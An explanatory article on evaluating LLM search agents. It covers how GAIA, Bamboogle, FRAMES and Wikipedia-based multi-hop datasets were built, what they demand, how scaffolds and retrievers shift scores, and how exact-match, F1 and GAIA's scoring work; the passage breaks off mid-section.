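# Evaluating search agents on multi-step question answering: what GAIA, Bamboogle, FRAMES and similar benchmarks measure

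## What a search agent is and what it is asked to do

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by calling a search tool, reading the results, and repeating this until it can give an answer. *A Survey of LLM-based Deep Search Agents* (Xi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agent plans its own searches, choosing what to look up next based on what it has found. Earlier systems mostly did less. In basic retrieval-augmented generation, a program runs one search on the user's question and adds the results to the prompt of the model, which answers from them. OpenAI's Deep Research is a search agent, and so are many smaller research models that anyone can download.

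Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, such as GAIA, Bamboogle and FRAMES. The main result is usually the percentage of questions an agent gets right. Many of these questions are "multi-hop", which means the agent needs the fact from one lookup, or "hop", to make the next.

### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the record of a small agent working on a two-hop question about the city and state where the singer behind a women's fragrance called Curious was born. The reference answer is McComb, Mississippi. The agent has to identify the singer before it can look up the birthplace.

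The agent first writes a one-sentence plan that essentially restates the question. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information". The program around the model sends the query to a search engine and adds the results to the model's input. One result is an encyclopedia article that names Britney Spears. The model restates the task with her name in it and writes a second query, "Britney Spears birthplace". This returns a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi, which is enough to answer the question. The agent still searches once more, for "McComb, Mississippi location", and gets an article about the town. It then summarizes its findings in a sentence and gives McComb, Mississippi as its final answer.

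Jin and colleagues describe the third search as self-verification, and it may have been. But it looks at least as much like confusion, because just before it the model wrote that it still had to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. An end-to-end benchmark scores only the final answer, so this run earns one point in either case. An agent that skipped the third search would earn the same point, and so would one that never searched and happened to guess McComb.

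Answering without a search tool is called closed-book answering. Jin and colleagues also gave the perfume question to a model trained without search. It wrote that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston. The term comes from a comparison with exams in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020), which likens such a model to a student who has to memorize the material beforehand. The paper's best models got about 60% on the test set of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Those models had around 11 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A correct answer from a search agent is therefore weak evidence that searching helped, unless someone has checked what the same model answers without it.

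### The scaffold and the retrieval environment

Search-R1 wraps the model in a short program. The program instructs the model to reason first, put any search query between one pair of markers, and put its final answer between another. It lets the model write until it closes either pair. If the model has written a query, the program runs the search, inserts the top three passages, and lets the model continue; if it has written an answer, the program stops. If the model produces neither, the program inserts a line telling it to rethink. The program also stops when the model reaches a maximum number of actions, four by default.

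This surrounding program is called the scaffold, or in many papers the harness. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) lists its parts as prompts, tools, memory mechanisms and control logic. Some scaffolds are much more elaborate than the one in Search-R1. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) allows up to ten tool calls and adds a separate reading agent, which goes through a web page segment by segment, takes notes on whatever is relevant to the question, and moves on if the opening segments look useless. The main model receives only these notes, not the full page. Scaffold design can matter as much as the choice of model. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model.

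The retrieval environment is whatever the search tool searches, which can be a fixed local collection or the live web. Search-R1 uses a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, while *CORE* (2026) describes one collection of 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles from November 2023 and another of about 553 million web documents. DeepResearcher searches the live web.

Zheng and colleagues object that testing on a fixed collection assumes the answer is in it, whereas on the real web the answer may be missing, out of date or buried in a badly built page. *UniACE* (2026) objects to live search because pages change, move or disappear, which makes comparisons over time unfair. Both objections seem right. The second is more damaging when comparing two agents, since agents tested a few months apart may not have faced the same task.

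Even with the collection fixed, the search engine can vary. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 830 very hard questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, first with BM25, a classic method that matches words, and then with a newer retriever that compares numerical representations of the query and the document. GPT-4.1's score rose from 14.6% to 35.4%, and GPT-5's from 55.9% to 70.1%. The language models, questions and documents were the same in both conditions. Without the search engine's name, GPT-4.1's two scores could easily be mistaken for those of two different models.

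### How agents are built, and why training data matters

The simplest way to build a search agent is to write instructions for an existing model. Developers can also fine-tune the model on example searches, though *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) points out that good examples are hard to collect in bulk. Since 2025, many research groups have instead used reinforcement learning with an outcome reward. The model practises on questions with known answers and gets a reward for a correct final answer, however it got there. In Search-R1, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepResearcher gives partial credit for overlapping words and −1 for a badly formatted response.

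One common training method, called GRPO, shows what this kind of reward can and cannot teach. The model attempts the same question several times. Each attempt *i* then gets an "advantage", which is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

advantage of *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of five attempts is correct, the mean reward is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so the correct attempt gets +2 and the other four get −0.5 each. Training makes the text of the correct attempt more likely and that of the others less likely. Everything the model wrote in an attempt gets the same value. If the perfume run were the correct one, its unnecessary third search would get +2 along with the two useful ones.

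In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied how agents trained this way search. In about 23% of cases, their smaller agent skipped the search tool, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. It got 19.8% of answers right in those runs and 52.0% in the rest. Some of that gap may exist because harder questions lead to both faulty searches and wrong answers. But when Wang and colleagues first rewarded the agent for retrieving text that contained the answer, and only afterwards for answering correctly, the share of faulty runs fell to about 7% and accuracy rose. Other recent methods, including *ARBOR* (2026), also reward individual steps of the search.

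An outcome reward also makes it essential to keep training and test questions apart. An agent that has practised on a question may have learned its answer, and a test on that question would then measure memory. The usual precaution is to split a dataset at random into training and test portions, but this can leave near-identical questions in both. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked samples from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. About a third of the test questions had a paraphrase in the training portion, usually one that differed by a word or two. One closed-book model scored 67.6% on the Natural Questions items with such a paraphrase, but 0.8% on items whose answers never appeared in the training data. That model predates search agents, but Search-R1 and DeepResearcher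 both use these datasets.

Papers therefore tend to report both in-domain and out-of-domain results. A dataset is in-domain for an agent if the agent was trained on its training portion, and out-of-domain otherwise. The same dataset can therefore be in-domain for one agent and out-of-domain for another. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, so TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are out-of-domain for it. Zheng and colleagues trained DeepResearcher on all four, so all four are in-domain for it. Even an out-of-domain dataset can resemble the training data, since it can draw on the same encyclopedia and have similar kinds of question and answers of the same length.

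### Where an agent can fail

An agent can go wrong in its plan, its searches, its reading of the results, or the wording of its final answer. Jin and colleagues print several runs that failed for very different reasons.

One question asks which award the expansion of the article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" was a finalist for. A sensible plan would be to identify the expansion, Nicholas Carr's book *The Shallows*, and then look up its awards. The agent instead sent nearly the whole question to the search engine three times, kept getting passages about the article, and answered "National Magazine Award". The reference answer is the Pulitzer Prize.

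Another question asks for the director of a film identified only by two of its actors, Steve Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television western *Bonanza*. Here the agent's plan was fine. It correctly identified the second actor as Ray Teal and searched for a film with both men in it. The search engine returned a passage about Cochran that did not answer the question, and the agent sent the same query again. It then put Sam Peckinpah's name into a query for no apparent reason, and gave Peckinpah as its answer. The reference answer is Louis King.

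Reading failures are easier to see when researchers control what the agent receives. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of the search results and found that agents often didn't open it. In a separate test without search, they gave the model passages containing the answer. One model, Nemotron, still lost 16.1 percentage points of accuracy when the conversation also included its own earlier wrong answer, stated confidently.

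An agent can find the information it needs and still be marked wrong for how it words the final answer. One question in Jin and colleagues' collection asks for the title of the first album by the band Weezer. The agent retrieved a passage that describes the album as self-titled and often referred to as "The Blue Album". It repeated both facts but answered "Weezer", which was marked wrong because the reference answer is "The Blue Album". A human marker might well have accepted it. Jin and colleagues blame poor decomposition of the question and misleading passages, but that is hard to reconcile with the record, since one search had found what was needed. An agent can also fail at this stage by giving no answer, as Nemotron did in 19 of 51 runs where Pagadala and colleagues had given it the decisive passage.

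All of these failures score zero, and correct answers can be just as uninformative. Asked whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, Search-R1 correctly chose Henry. It had retrieved Henry's date of birth, but the date it gave for Hoyer doesn't appear in the passages Jin and colleagues print. They shortened those passages, so the date may have been in a part they cut, or it may have come from the model's memory. A guess between the two names would also have been right half the time.

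The same problem remains after averaging over hundreds of questions. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus with the same scaffold and search engine. Kimi K2.6 scored 69.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 68.6%, which would give a developer no reason to treat them differently. Liu and Zhu then sorted the failures by whether the search results had ever included a document sufficient to derive the answer. They had in a little over half of Kimi's failures and a little under half of DeepSeek's. But Kimi often ran out of time or turns without answering, while DeepSeek almost never did. When Kimi did give a wrong answer, it had already retrieved the evidence about three quarters of the time. Better search would do little for those cases, but it could help with more than half of DeepSeek's failures.

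Comparing methods raises the same difficulty. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, consider two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran in the same scaffold, with the same retrieval environment, scoring and budget, the difference supports a claim about the models under those conditions. If each ran in a scaffold its developers had tuned for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the four-point difference could have come from any part of either. The higher-scoring method might also have trained on questions much like the test questions, known more of the answers beforehand, or had a lucky run. What we can conclude from a higher score depends on which of these explanations the evidence can rule out.

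## How the question sets were built and what they demand

A benchmark's questions determine what an agent has to do to answer correctly, so the first thing to consult when interpreting a score is the makers' account of how they wrote and checked those questions. Most papers on search agents report results on six large datasets based on Wikipedia and on a much smaller one called Bamboogle. Many add GAIA or FRAMES, which are harder. Several of these datasets were made before search agents existed, and for other uses.

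### The Wikipedia sets

Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA ask for a single fact. Natural Questions consists of queries that people typed into Google, with answers from Wikipedia pages. It has about 307,000 training questions, and about 8,000 each for development and testing. According to the dataset notes in *ParallelSearch* (2025), a paper about agents that run several searches at once, people score 76% F1 on the short answers in Natural Questions. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. The human score is a more sensible point of comparison for an agent's F1 than 100%.

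TriviaQA has 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, each paired with about six evidence documents that were collected afterwards. A program generated PopQA's roughly 14,000 questions by filling in templates with facts from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, and each comes with the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page. Many are about obscure people and things, which a model is less likely to have learned about in training, so PopQA is probably the best of these three sets for telling search apart from memory.

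HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions that each draw on at least two passages from Wikipedia. Most are "bridge" questions, where the agent needs one fact to look up the next, as in the perfume question. The rest are comparison questions, such as which of two people is older. The agent can look up those facts in either order or at the same time. 2WikiMultihopQA has 192,606 questions, which a program generated from Wikidata and Wikipedia using templates and logical rules. Besides chains and comparisons, it has "inference" questions, which rely on rules such as "a father's father is a grandfather", and "bridge comparison" questions, which chain facts and then compare the results.

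Some of these types are harder than others. *ParallelSearch* sorted the questions by type and tested the small agent Search-R1 on them. On HotpotQA, the agent answered 64.1% of comparison questions correctly but only 37.9% of bridge questions. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it answered 62.4% of comparison questions correctly but only 25.8% of those that require chaining or inferring facts. Lucky guesses between two names probably explain part of the difference. About 31% of all answers in 2WikiMultihopQA are "yes" or "no". An agent that improved only at comparisons could raise its overall score on either dataset without getting better at using one fact to find another.

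MuSiQue was designed to address a different weakness, which it calls shortcuts. The older multi-hop sets began as reading tests, in which the model received the relevant paragraphs along with some irrelevant ones. If the question is when the founder of a certain company was born, and only one paragraph contains a birth date, the model can copy that date and get credit for two hops without working out who founded the company.

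To prevent this, MuSiQue builds its questions from one-fact questions in five existing datasets. It pairs questions when the answer to one appears in the other, and selects pairs in which the second step depends on the first. The perfume question could have been made this way. "Who is the singer behind Curious?" has the answer Britney Spears, and "Where was Britney Spears born?" contains that name. Replacing the name with a description taken from the first question gives a two-hop question. Repeating the process gives chains of up to four hops.

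This seems to have worked. According to *ParallelSearch*, single-hop models scored about 30 F1 points lower on MuSiQue than on earlier sets, and the gap between people and machines was three times as wide. The main version has 24,814 questions, and a second version adds a nearly identical but unanswerable partner for each one. However, the method made the questions less readable. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (2023) describes many of the three-hop and four-hop questions as unnatural and hard even for people to follow, and it uses only the 1,252 two-hop questions in the development set, about half of the total. Some of an agent's failures on the longer questions may therefore come from confusing wording.

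It is less clear how much MuSiQue's protection against shortcuts helps when testing search agents. The dataset blocks shortcuts in a reading test that supplies at most 20 paragraphs. A search agent has to find its own paragraphs, usually among millions, so it can't use a shortcut such as picking out the only birth date on a page until it has found that page. But it can use shortcuts that a reading test doesn't offer, such as a web page that states both facts needed for the answer.

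The label "out-of-domain" also means less because of how these sets were built. 2WikiMultihopQA counts as out-of-domain for Search-R1, which trained on HotpotQA, but *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* describes it as a development of HotpotQA, and the two datasets share most of their question types. MuSiQue reuses questions from other public datasets, so an agent may have trained on very similar one-fact questions without having seen MuSiQue. Good results on these sets show that an agent can handle new questions, but they are much weaker evidence that it can handle new kinds of questions or sources.

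Papers also differ in which questions they use. Zheng and colleagues tested on 512 random questions from each large dataset. *OptiSet* (2026), a paper on choosing which retrieved passages to give a model, used 500 questions from HotpotQA and all 2,417 from MuSiQue's development set. Two results labelled "HotpotQA" may therefore come from mostly different questions.

### Bamboogle

Bamboogle has 125 two-hop questions, all written by hand. According to *ParallelSearch*, the writers read random Wikipedia articles and joined two unrelated facts about an article's subject. For instance, the space probe Voyager 2 was the first to approach Uranus and was launched on a Titan IIIE rocket, so they asked which rocket launched the first spacecraft to approach Uranus. They then put each question to a search engine and kept it only if the featured snippet, the short answer above the search results, was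 wrong.

The filter was meant to remove questions that an agent could answer by copying them into the search box. It worked for one search engine around 2022, and it doesn't guarantee that a question is hard once the agent has split it up. For example, a search for the first spacecraft to approach Uranus should lead to the article on Voyager 2, which also names the rocket. "Two-hop" here means that a question needs two facts, and both can be on the same page. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes every Bamboogle question as needing at least two documents, and *Erase to Improve* (2025) describes the information as scattered across several sources, but neither description fits the way the questions were written.

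Two other descriptions of Bamboogle are also unreliable. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists it under multiple-choice questions, but its questions have no answer options. *Role-Agent* (2026) describes it as designed to be unsolvable from a model's memory alone, but Zheng and colleagues tested a small model, with about 7 billion parameters, that answered 21.6% of the questions correctly without searching.

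The most consequential disagreement is over whether Wikipedia covers what Bamboogle asks. Zheng and colleagues write that the questions require knowledge beyond Wikipedia. They use this to explain why their agent DeepResearcher, which searches the live web, beat agents that search a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and they present the result as evidence for training on the live web. If they are right, Bamboogle tests whether an agent can find answers outside Wikipedia, which none of the larger sets do.

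Bamboogle's questions can probably be answered from Wikipedia. According to *ParallelSearch*, the question writers started from Wikipedia articles. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* also describes the questions as based on Wikipedia, and *OptiSet* describes the evidence as available there, even though a direct search often fails. In *Co-Evolving Graph and Text Memory for Training-Free Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Man and Nguyen (2026) gave a model with 8 billion parameters a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, together with Wikidata. It got 70.0% of Bamboogle's questions right by exact match, and 77.6% when another language model judged the answers. Their system can also search the web, but the set-up they describe for these experiments uses the Wikipedia copy.

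Zheng and colleagues compared DeepResearcher with other agents, including R1-Searcher, which they describe as searching the real web. But they also report that R1-Searcher restricts every query to English Wikipedia. It still answered 65.6% of Bamboogle's 125 questions correctly, against 72.8% for DeepResearcher, a difference of nine questions.

DeepResearcher may still be the better agent. It chose which pages to open and had a separate component for reading them, while R1-Searcher always summarized the first three results. The agents restricted to a fixed copy of Wikipedia may also have been at a disadvantage if some of the articles behind the questions were written or expanded after the copy was made. But none of these explanations requires knowledge from outside Wikipedia. A high score on Bamboogle is evidence that an agent can answer new two-hop questions about encyclopedia facts, but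 not that it can find information the encyclopedia leaves out.

It is also doubtful that Bamboogle still measures the "compositionality gap", as it was designed to. This gap is how much more often a model can answer both parts of a question separately than the whole question at once. *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested recent models without search and found little or no gap on Bamboogle. When a model got a whole question wrong, it was usually because it didn't know one of the two facts. If this carries over to agents with a search tool, most of the remaining difficulty lies in finding the facts rather than combining them.

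### GAIA

For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) created 466 questions meant to be simple for a person to understand but tedious to answer, each with one short answer that is easy to check. They thought too many benchmarks focused on tasks that are hard for people, such as law exams. GAIA tests general assistants, and searching the web is only one of the abilities it requires.

The GAIA team wrote some example questions and paid annotators to write more. Each question had to rely on a trustworthy source that was unlikely to disappear, and the answer could not already be on the internet in plain text. Two new annotators then answered each question independently. If they disagreed with the writer because the question was flawed, the team fixed or discarded it. Of 623 new questions, 68% passed without changes. The pass rate was 75% for the easiest questions and 47% for the hardest,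 which shows how hard it is to write a long question with only one defensible answer. Each finished question took about two hours of annotators' time.

One of the easiest questions asks how many people enrolled in a clinical trial, listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health, on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. The trial ran from January to May 2018. The annotator recorded eight steps:

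1. Search Google for the institutes' website.
2. Open it.
3. Search the site for the bacterium and acne.
4. Choose the clinical trials section.
5. Open the matching trial.
6. Check its dates.
7. Switch to the table view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrollment.

The answer is 90, and finding it took the annotator eight minutes.

GAIA sorts its questions into three levels, using the number of steps and tools that annotators needed:

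- **Level 1** (146 questions) generally needs no more than one tool and five steps.
- **Level 2** (245 questions) needs roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools.
- **Level 3** (75 questions) may need any number of steps and tools.

The acne question is in Level 1 despite its eight steps. Mialon and colleagues say the definitions are loose, and the levels matched how well 2023 models performed. But the steps are those a person took in a browser, and an agent may need far fewer. Another GAIA question asks where certain insect specimens from Vietnam ended up. GPT-4 with a browsing tool answered it after one search, because the title of the first result contained the answer, St. Petersburg. So a success at Level 2 or 3 does not in itself show that the agent planned and carried out a long search.

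Many GAIA questions need something other than search. One comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. Another shows a photograph of a pint of ice cream and asks how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard. A third is a logic puzzle about a broken Rubik's cube and requires no outside information. An agent that searches perfectly but can't open a spreadsheet, look at an image or listen to a recording will lose points.

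Mialon and colleagues report that GAIA has 166 questions with published answers, now usually called the validation split, and 300 whose answers are kept secret for a public leaderboard. The usual breakdown of the validation split, however, adds up to 165, with 53 questions at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3. Many papers on search agents, including *ReThinker* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), use only the 103 validation questions that consist entirely of text. *ReThinker* also uses a language model to mark the answers, whereas GAIA's own scoring program looks for a near-exact match. A "GAIA score" can therefore refer to the hidden questions, the public ones, or only the public ones without files and images. The last of these is the closest to a test of search, but it is a poor measure of the mixed abilities that GAIA was built to test.

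When GAIA came out in November 2023, people got 92% of the questions right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. Newer systems score far higher, so the comparison is now history. The breakdown still helps to show what the questions demand:

| Launch results, 2023 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% |
| GPT-4 with plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4 without tools | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% |
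| Typing the question into a search engine | 7.4% | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows that the question writers mostly succeeded in avoiding questions whose answers appear on the first page of search results. GPT-4 without tools still got some questions right, which Mialon and colleagues attribute mainly to facts it memorized in training.

Neither headline figure is a clean baseline. The human score comes from the annotators who checked the questions, and it excludes questions that were rejected because neither of the two checkers agreed with the writer. This raises the human score, but it can't account for most of the gap with GPT-4. If every attempt at a rejected question counted as a human error, people would still have got about 63% right (0.68 × 0.92), which is four times GPT-4's score.

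The 15% figure for GPT-4 is also generous because it depended on human help. At the time, users had to choose plugins by hand, and the researchers picked the ones they thought would suit each question. They call the result an "oracle" estimate and note that nobody could reproduce it exactly, since plugins kept changing and disappearing.

### FRAMES

GAIA questions require a mix of abilities, which makes it hard to tell why an agent failed. Failures on FRAMES are easier to diagnose because each question comes with a list of the Wikipedia articles its writer used. Researchers can give a model those articles and see what it still gets wrong.

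In *Fact, Fetch, and Reason*, Krishna, Krishna and colleagues (2024) first tried using a language model to write the questions. More than 30% of the results contained made-up questions or answers, and the model struggled to write questions that strictly needed more than four articles. The team then had human writers produce 824 questions that need between 2 and 15 articles each. About 36% need two articles, 35% need three and 16% need four, so only about 13% need five or more.

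The writers labelled each question with one or more of five types of reasoning:

- **Numerical reasoning** involves counting or calculating, such as how many times faster a certain bird is than the fastest human.
- **Tabular reasoning** involves reading a table or an information box, for instance to find a cricketer's runs in the 1983 World Cup.
- **Multiple constraints** means finding the one thing that fits several conditions, such as an airport near the junction of two named highways.
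- **Temporal reasoning** involves working along a timeline, for example to find who won an Oscar sixteen years before another event.
- **Post-processing** means doing something to the answer at the end, such as converting a year into Roman numerals.

Multiple constraints is the most common type, at about 36%, followed by numerical reasoning at about 20%.

Several checks address weaknesses of the older sets. Three months after collecting the questions, annotators reviewed them and removed the 5.5% whose answers were no longer true. They added dates to questions whose answers could change, and removed all yes-or-no questions because a model could often guess the answers. Any model will have been trained on much of Wikipedia, so the questions generally require some operation on the facts in addition to recalling them. A model that has memorized the facts can still do the operation without searching.

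Krishna and colleagues measured how much it can do that way. They tested two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5, and a language model marked the answers after the team had checked its judgments against people's. These are results from 2024, and current models would do better in every row:

| What the model received | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 0.408 | 0.263 |
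| Two articles from one search | 0.452 | 0.288 |
| Four articles from one search | 0.474 | 0.315 |
| Articles from repeated searches, best setting | 0.66 | not given |
| All the articles the writer used | 0.729 | 0.665 |

The first row shows a closed-book test, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro answered two in five FRAMES questions correctly without search. A system that scores 0.5 on FRAMES may therefore be gaining very little from its search tool.

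In the next two rows, a program searched Wikipedia once, using the question as the query and ranking articles with BM25, the word-matching method. This helped only slightly because the search found few of the articles the model needed, an average of 15% when it retrieved four. A question about the capital's state and a groundhog's predictions, for example, shares few words with some of the pages needed to answer it.

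For the repeated searches, the model wrote several queries, received the best-matching articles for each, and then wrote new queries based on what it had read. In the best setting it did this five times, with five queries each time and ten articles per query, so it could collect up to 250 articles before answering. With two articles per query and no advice on how to search, repeated searching raised accuracy only from about 0.45 to 0.52, because the model kept writing similar queries and didn't recover after searching in the wrong direction. The larger gain came after the researchers added examples of good search sequences and told the model to avoid repeating itself and to think step by step.

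These figures allow a rough calculation of how much of the possible benefit from retrieval the repeated searches achieved:

(0.66 − 0.408) / (0.729 − 0.408) ≈ 0.79

The same calculation for one search with four articles gives about 0.21. The two methods' ordinary accuracy scores are 0.66 and 0.474, which makes the difference between them look much smaller than it is. The calculation assumes the same model answers in every case, and would be less meaningful if the prompts differed greatly.

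Pro's lead over Flash also shrank from 14.5 percentage points with only the question to 6.4 points with all the right articles. Much of Pro's closed-book lead presumably came from knowing facts that Flash could read in the articles.

Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.729 when it was given every article that the question writer had used, so it still got 27% of the questions wrong. About 80% of those errors were on questions that involved numbers, tables or post-processing. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the model had the facts it needed but failed to reason through them. Better search can't easily fix such errors, so a search agent with the same model and a perfect search tool might not have scored much higher.

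Another test makes this explanation more plausible. Alazraki and colleagues gave 61 models short problems that combine a common-sense judgment with a single sum. The models typically solved both parts separately in nearly 75% of cases, but their median accuracy on the combined problems was 42%. The researchers didn't find a gap like this on Bamboogle. FRAMES questions often combine looking something up with calculating, so models may lose points on them for a similar reason, although the short problems involved no searching or long reading.

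Still, "reasoning" is too narrow a name for the failures in that 27%. Finding one figure in several full Wikipedia articles also tests reading, and a model can overlook a row in a table without reasoning badly. The model had no calculator, and some of the reference answers may be wrong. The score of 0.729 is not a true upper limit, though Krishna and colleagues call it one, because the model did better on numerical questions after its own repeated searches than when it received all the right articles. The instruction to think step by step may be the reason, in which case part of the shortfall came from how the researchers prompted the model. The safest conclusion is that in 2024 a strong model with the right articles still failed on about a quarter of the questions, mostly where it had to work with the facts after finding them.

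The evidence for FRAMES is all on Wikipedia, as it is for Bamboogle, so it can be misleading to treat FRAMES as a test of searching the web, as is sometimes done. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on the six large Wikipedia sets and Bamboogle using a local copy of Wikipedia, and then on FRAMES and GAIA using an online search service. They present the second group as out-of-domain tasks with more complex real-world information. When the same agent does worse on FRAMES, we can't tell from its score whether the harder questions or the noisier search results are responsible.

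### The sets side by side

FRAMES and Bamboogle have no training set, so by the usual definition they are out-of-domain for every agent, even one trained on thousands of questions that imitate theirs. The table gives the other main differences. Its "tools" column lists the tools a typical question calls for, though a model may always answer from memory instead.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the questions | Hops | Tools | Form of the answer |
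|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | about 323,000 | Google queries, with answers in Wikipedia | 1 | Search | Short phrase |
| TriviaQA | about 95,000 | Trivia enthusiasts | Mostly 1 | Search | Short phrase |
| PopQA | about 14,000 | Templates filled from Wikidata | 1 | Search | Usually a name |
| HotpotQA | about 113,000 | Wikipedia passages | Usually 2 | Search | Short phrase, or yes/no |
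| 2WikiMultihopQA | 192,606 | Templates, Wikidata and Wikipedia | 2 or more | Search | Short phrase, date, or yes/no |
| MuSiQue | 24,814 | One-fact questions joined together | 2 to 4 | Search | Short phrase |
| Bamboogle | 125 | People reading random Wikipedia articles | 2 | Search | Short phrase |
| GAIA | 466 | People using websites, files and puzzles | Varies; counted in steps | Search, browser, code, file and image readers | Number, few words, or list |
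| FRAMES | 824 | People combining Wikipedia articles | 2 to 15 articles | Search, often with calculation | Short answer, never yes/no |

Nearly all of the difficulty in BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, is in the search. According to *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning*, it has 1,266 plain-text questions that people wrote using the internet. The writers looked for facts that are very hard to find but easy to check, and agents can't count on Wikipedia having the answer, as they can for FRAMES. Unlike GAIA, BrowseComp doesn't require agents to open spreadsheets or interpret photographs, so a low score points more directly to a problem with searching. The score doesn't show whether the agent failed to find the right page or misread it, because BrowseComp, unlike BrowseComp-Plus, doesn't come with a collection of the relevant pages.

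## How answers are scored

Every question set described so far comes with reference answers, but the methods for checking an agent's answer against them differ. Papers that use the older Wikipedia sets usually apply a fixed rule to compare the words of the two answers. GAIA has its own scoring program, and many recent papers use a second language model to judge the match. The same answer can be right under one method and wrong under another, so readers need to know the method to interpret a score.

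### Exact match and F1

Exact match, or EM, gives an answer 1 point if it is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise. The program first normalizes both texts to remove differences that shouldn't matter. The code of llmp, a software library, follows the usual steps:

1. Change capitals to lower case.
2. Delete punctuation.
3. Delete the words "a", "an" and "the".
4. Reduce repeated spaces to one.

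After these steps, "The Blue Album." and "blue album" are identical. Some researchers use fewer steps. Zheng and colleagues mention only converting to lower case and removing punctuation, so an extra "the" could lower an agent's score in their tests but not in others.

F1 gives partial credit for shared words. The program splits both normalized texts into words and calculates:

precision = shared words / words in the agent's answer

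recall = shared words / words in the reference

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the question is what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, and the reference answer is "1889". An agent that correctly answers "It was completed in 1889" gets an exact match score of 0. One of its five words is in the reference, so precision is 0.2. Recall is 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.2 × 1 / 1.2, or about 0.33.

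Suppose the reference is "March 3, 1990" and the agent answers "March 4, 1990". Exact match is again 0. But the dates share two of three words, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67, which gives the wrong date twice the F1 score of the correct year.

Exact match (EM) scores are usually too low because EM rejects many correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. It rarely accepts a wrong answer if the reference is right. F1 scores can be too low or too high. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, F1 was mostly well below the share of answers that a language model judged correct, but a small model that answered PopQA questions without search got an F1 of 17.0, while the judge accepted only 15.0% of its answers.

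A strict scoring rule can also produce a false effect. Pagadala and colleagues tested a small model with and without a wrong hint in the conversation. All 800 answers were correct, but their program counted only 154 of 400 as correct without the hint and none of 400 with it, which looked like strong evidence that the hint misled the model. The prompt had asked the model to cite its source, and the program read the citation marker as part of the answer. The model added the marker more often with the hint than without it.

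### Looking for the reference inside the answer

A looser rule marks an answer correct if the reference appears anywhere in it. *QAgent* (2025) calls this "non-strict EM", and *Agent-as-Tool* (2025) calls it cover exact match. Under this rule, "It was completed in 1889" is correct, but "March 4, 1990" is still wrong.

Checking only whether an answer contains the reference lets an agent gain by writing more. If the reference is "1887", then "Either 1887 or 1889" counts as correct, and so does a list of every year in the 1880s. *QAgent* therefore also reports F1, which extra words lower. Very short references can also match by accident, as "no" does inside "Norway". In their main search experiments, Pagadala and colleagues accept a partial match only if the matching text is longer than three characters.

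*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) counts a MuSiQue answer as correct if it matches the reference, contains the reference plus at most three extra words, or has an F1 of at least 0.8. If the reference is "1889", the correct answer "It was completed in 1889" fails because it has four extra words. When the reference has five words, a five-word answer with one wrong word has an F1 of exactly 0.8 and passes, even if that word makes the whole answer wrong.

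The scoring rule can change how large an improvement looks. On Bamboogle, *Agent-as-Tool* reports that its system beats a version of Search-R1 with web search by 4.8 points under exact match and by 3.2 points under cover exact match. Bamboogle has 125 questions, so these leads amount to six questions and four questions. Some of the lead under exact match may therefore come from answers with fewer extra words.

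### GAIA's quasi-exact match

Mialon and colleagues wanted GAIA's scoring to be automatic, so each answer has to be a number, a few words, or a list. They use a system prompt to tell the agent to end with "FINAL ANSWER:" and then the answer. Unless the question specifies otherwise, the agent should leave out commas and units in numbers, and articles and abbreviations in text.

The scoring program, which Hugging Face hosts, picks a rule according to the form of the reference:

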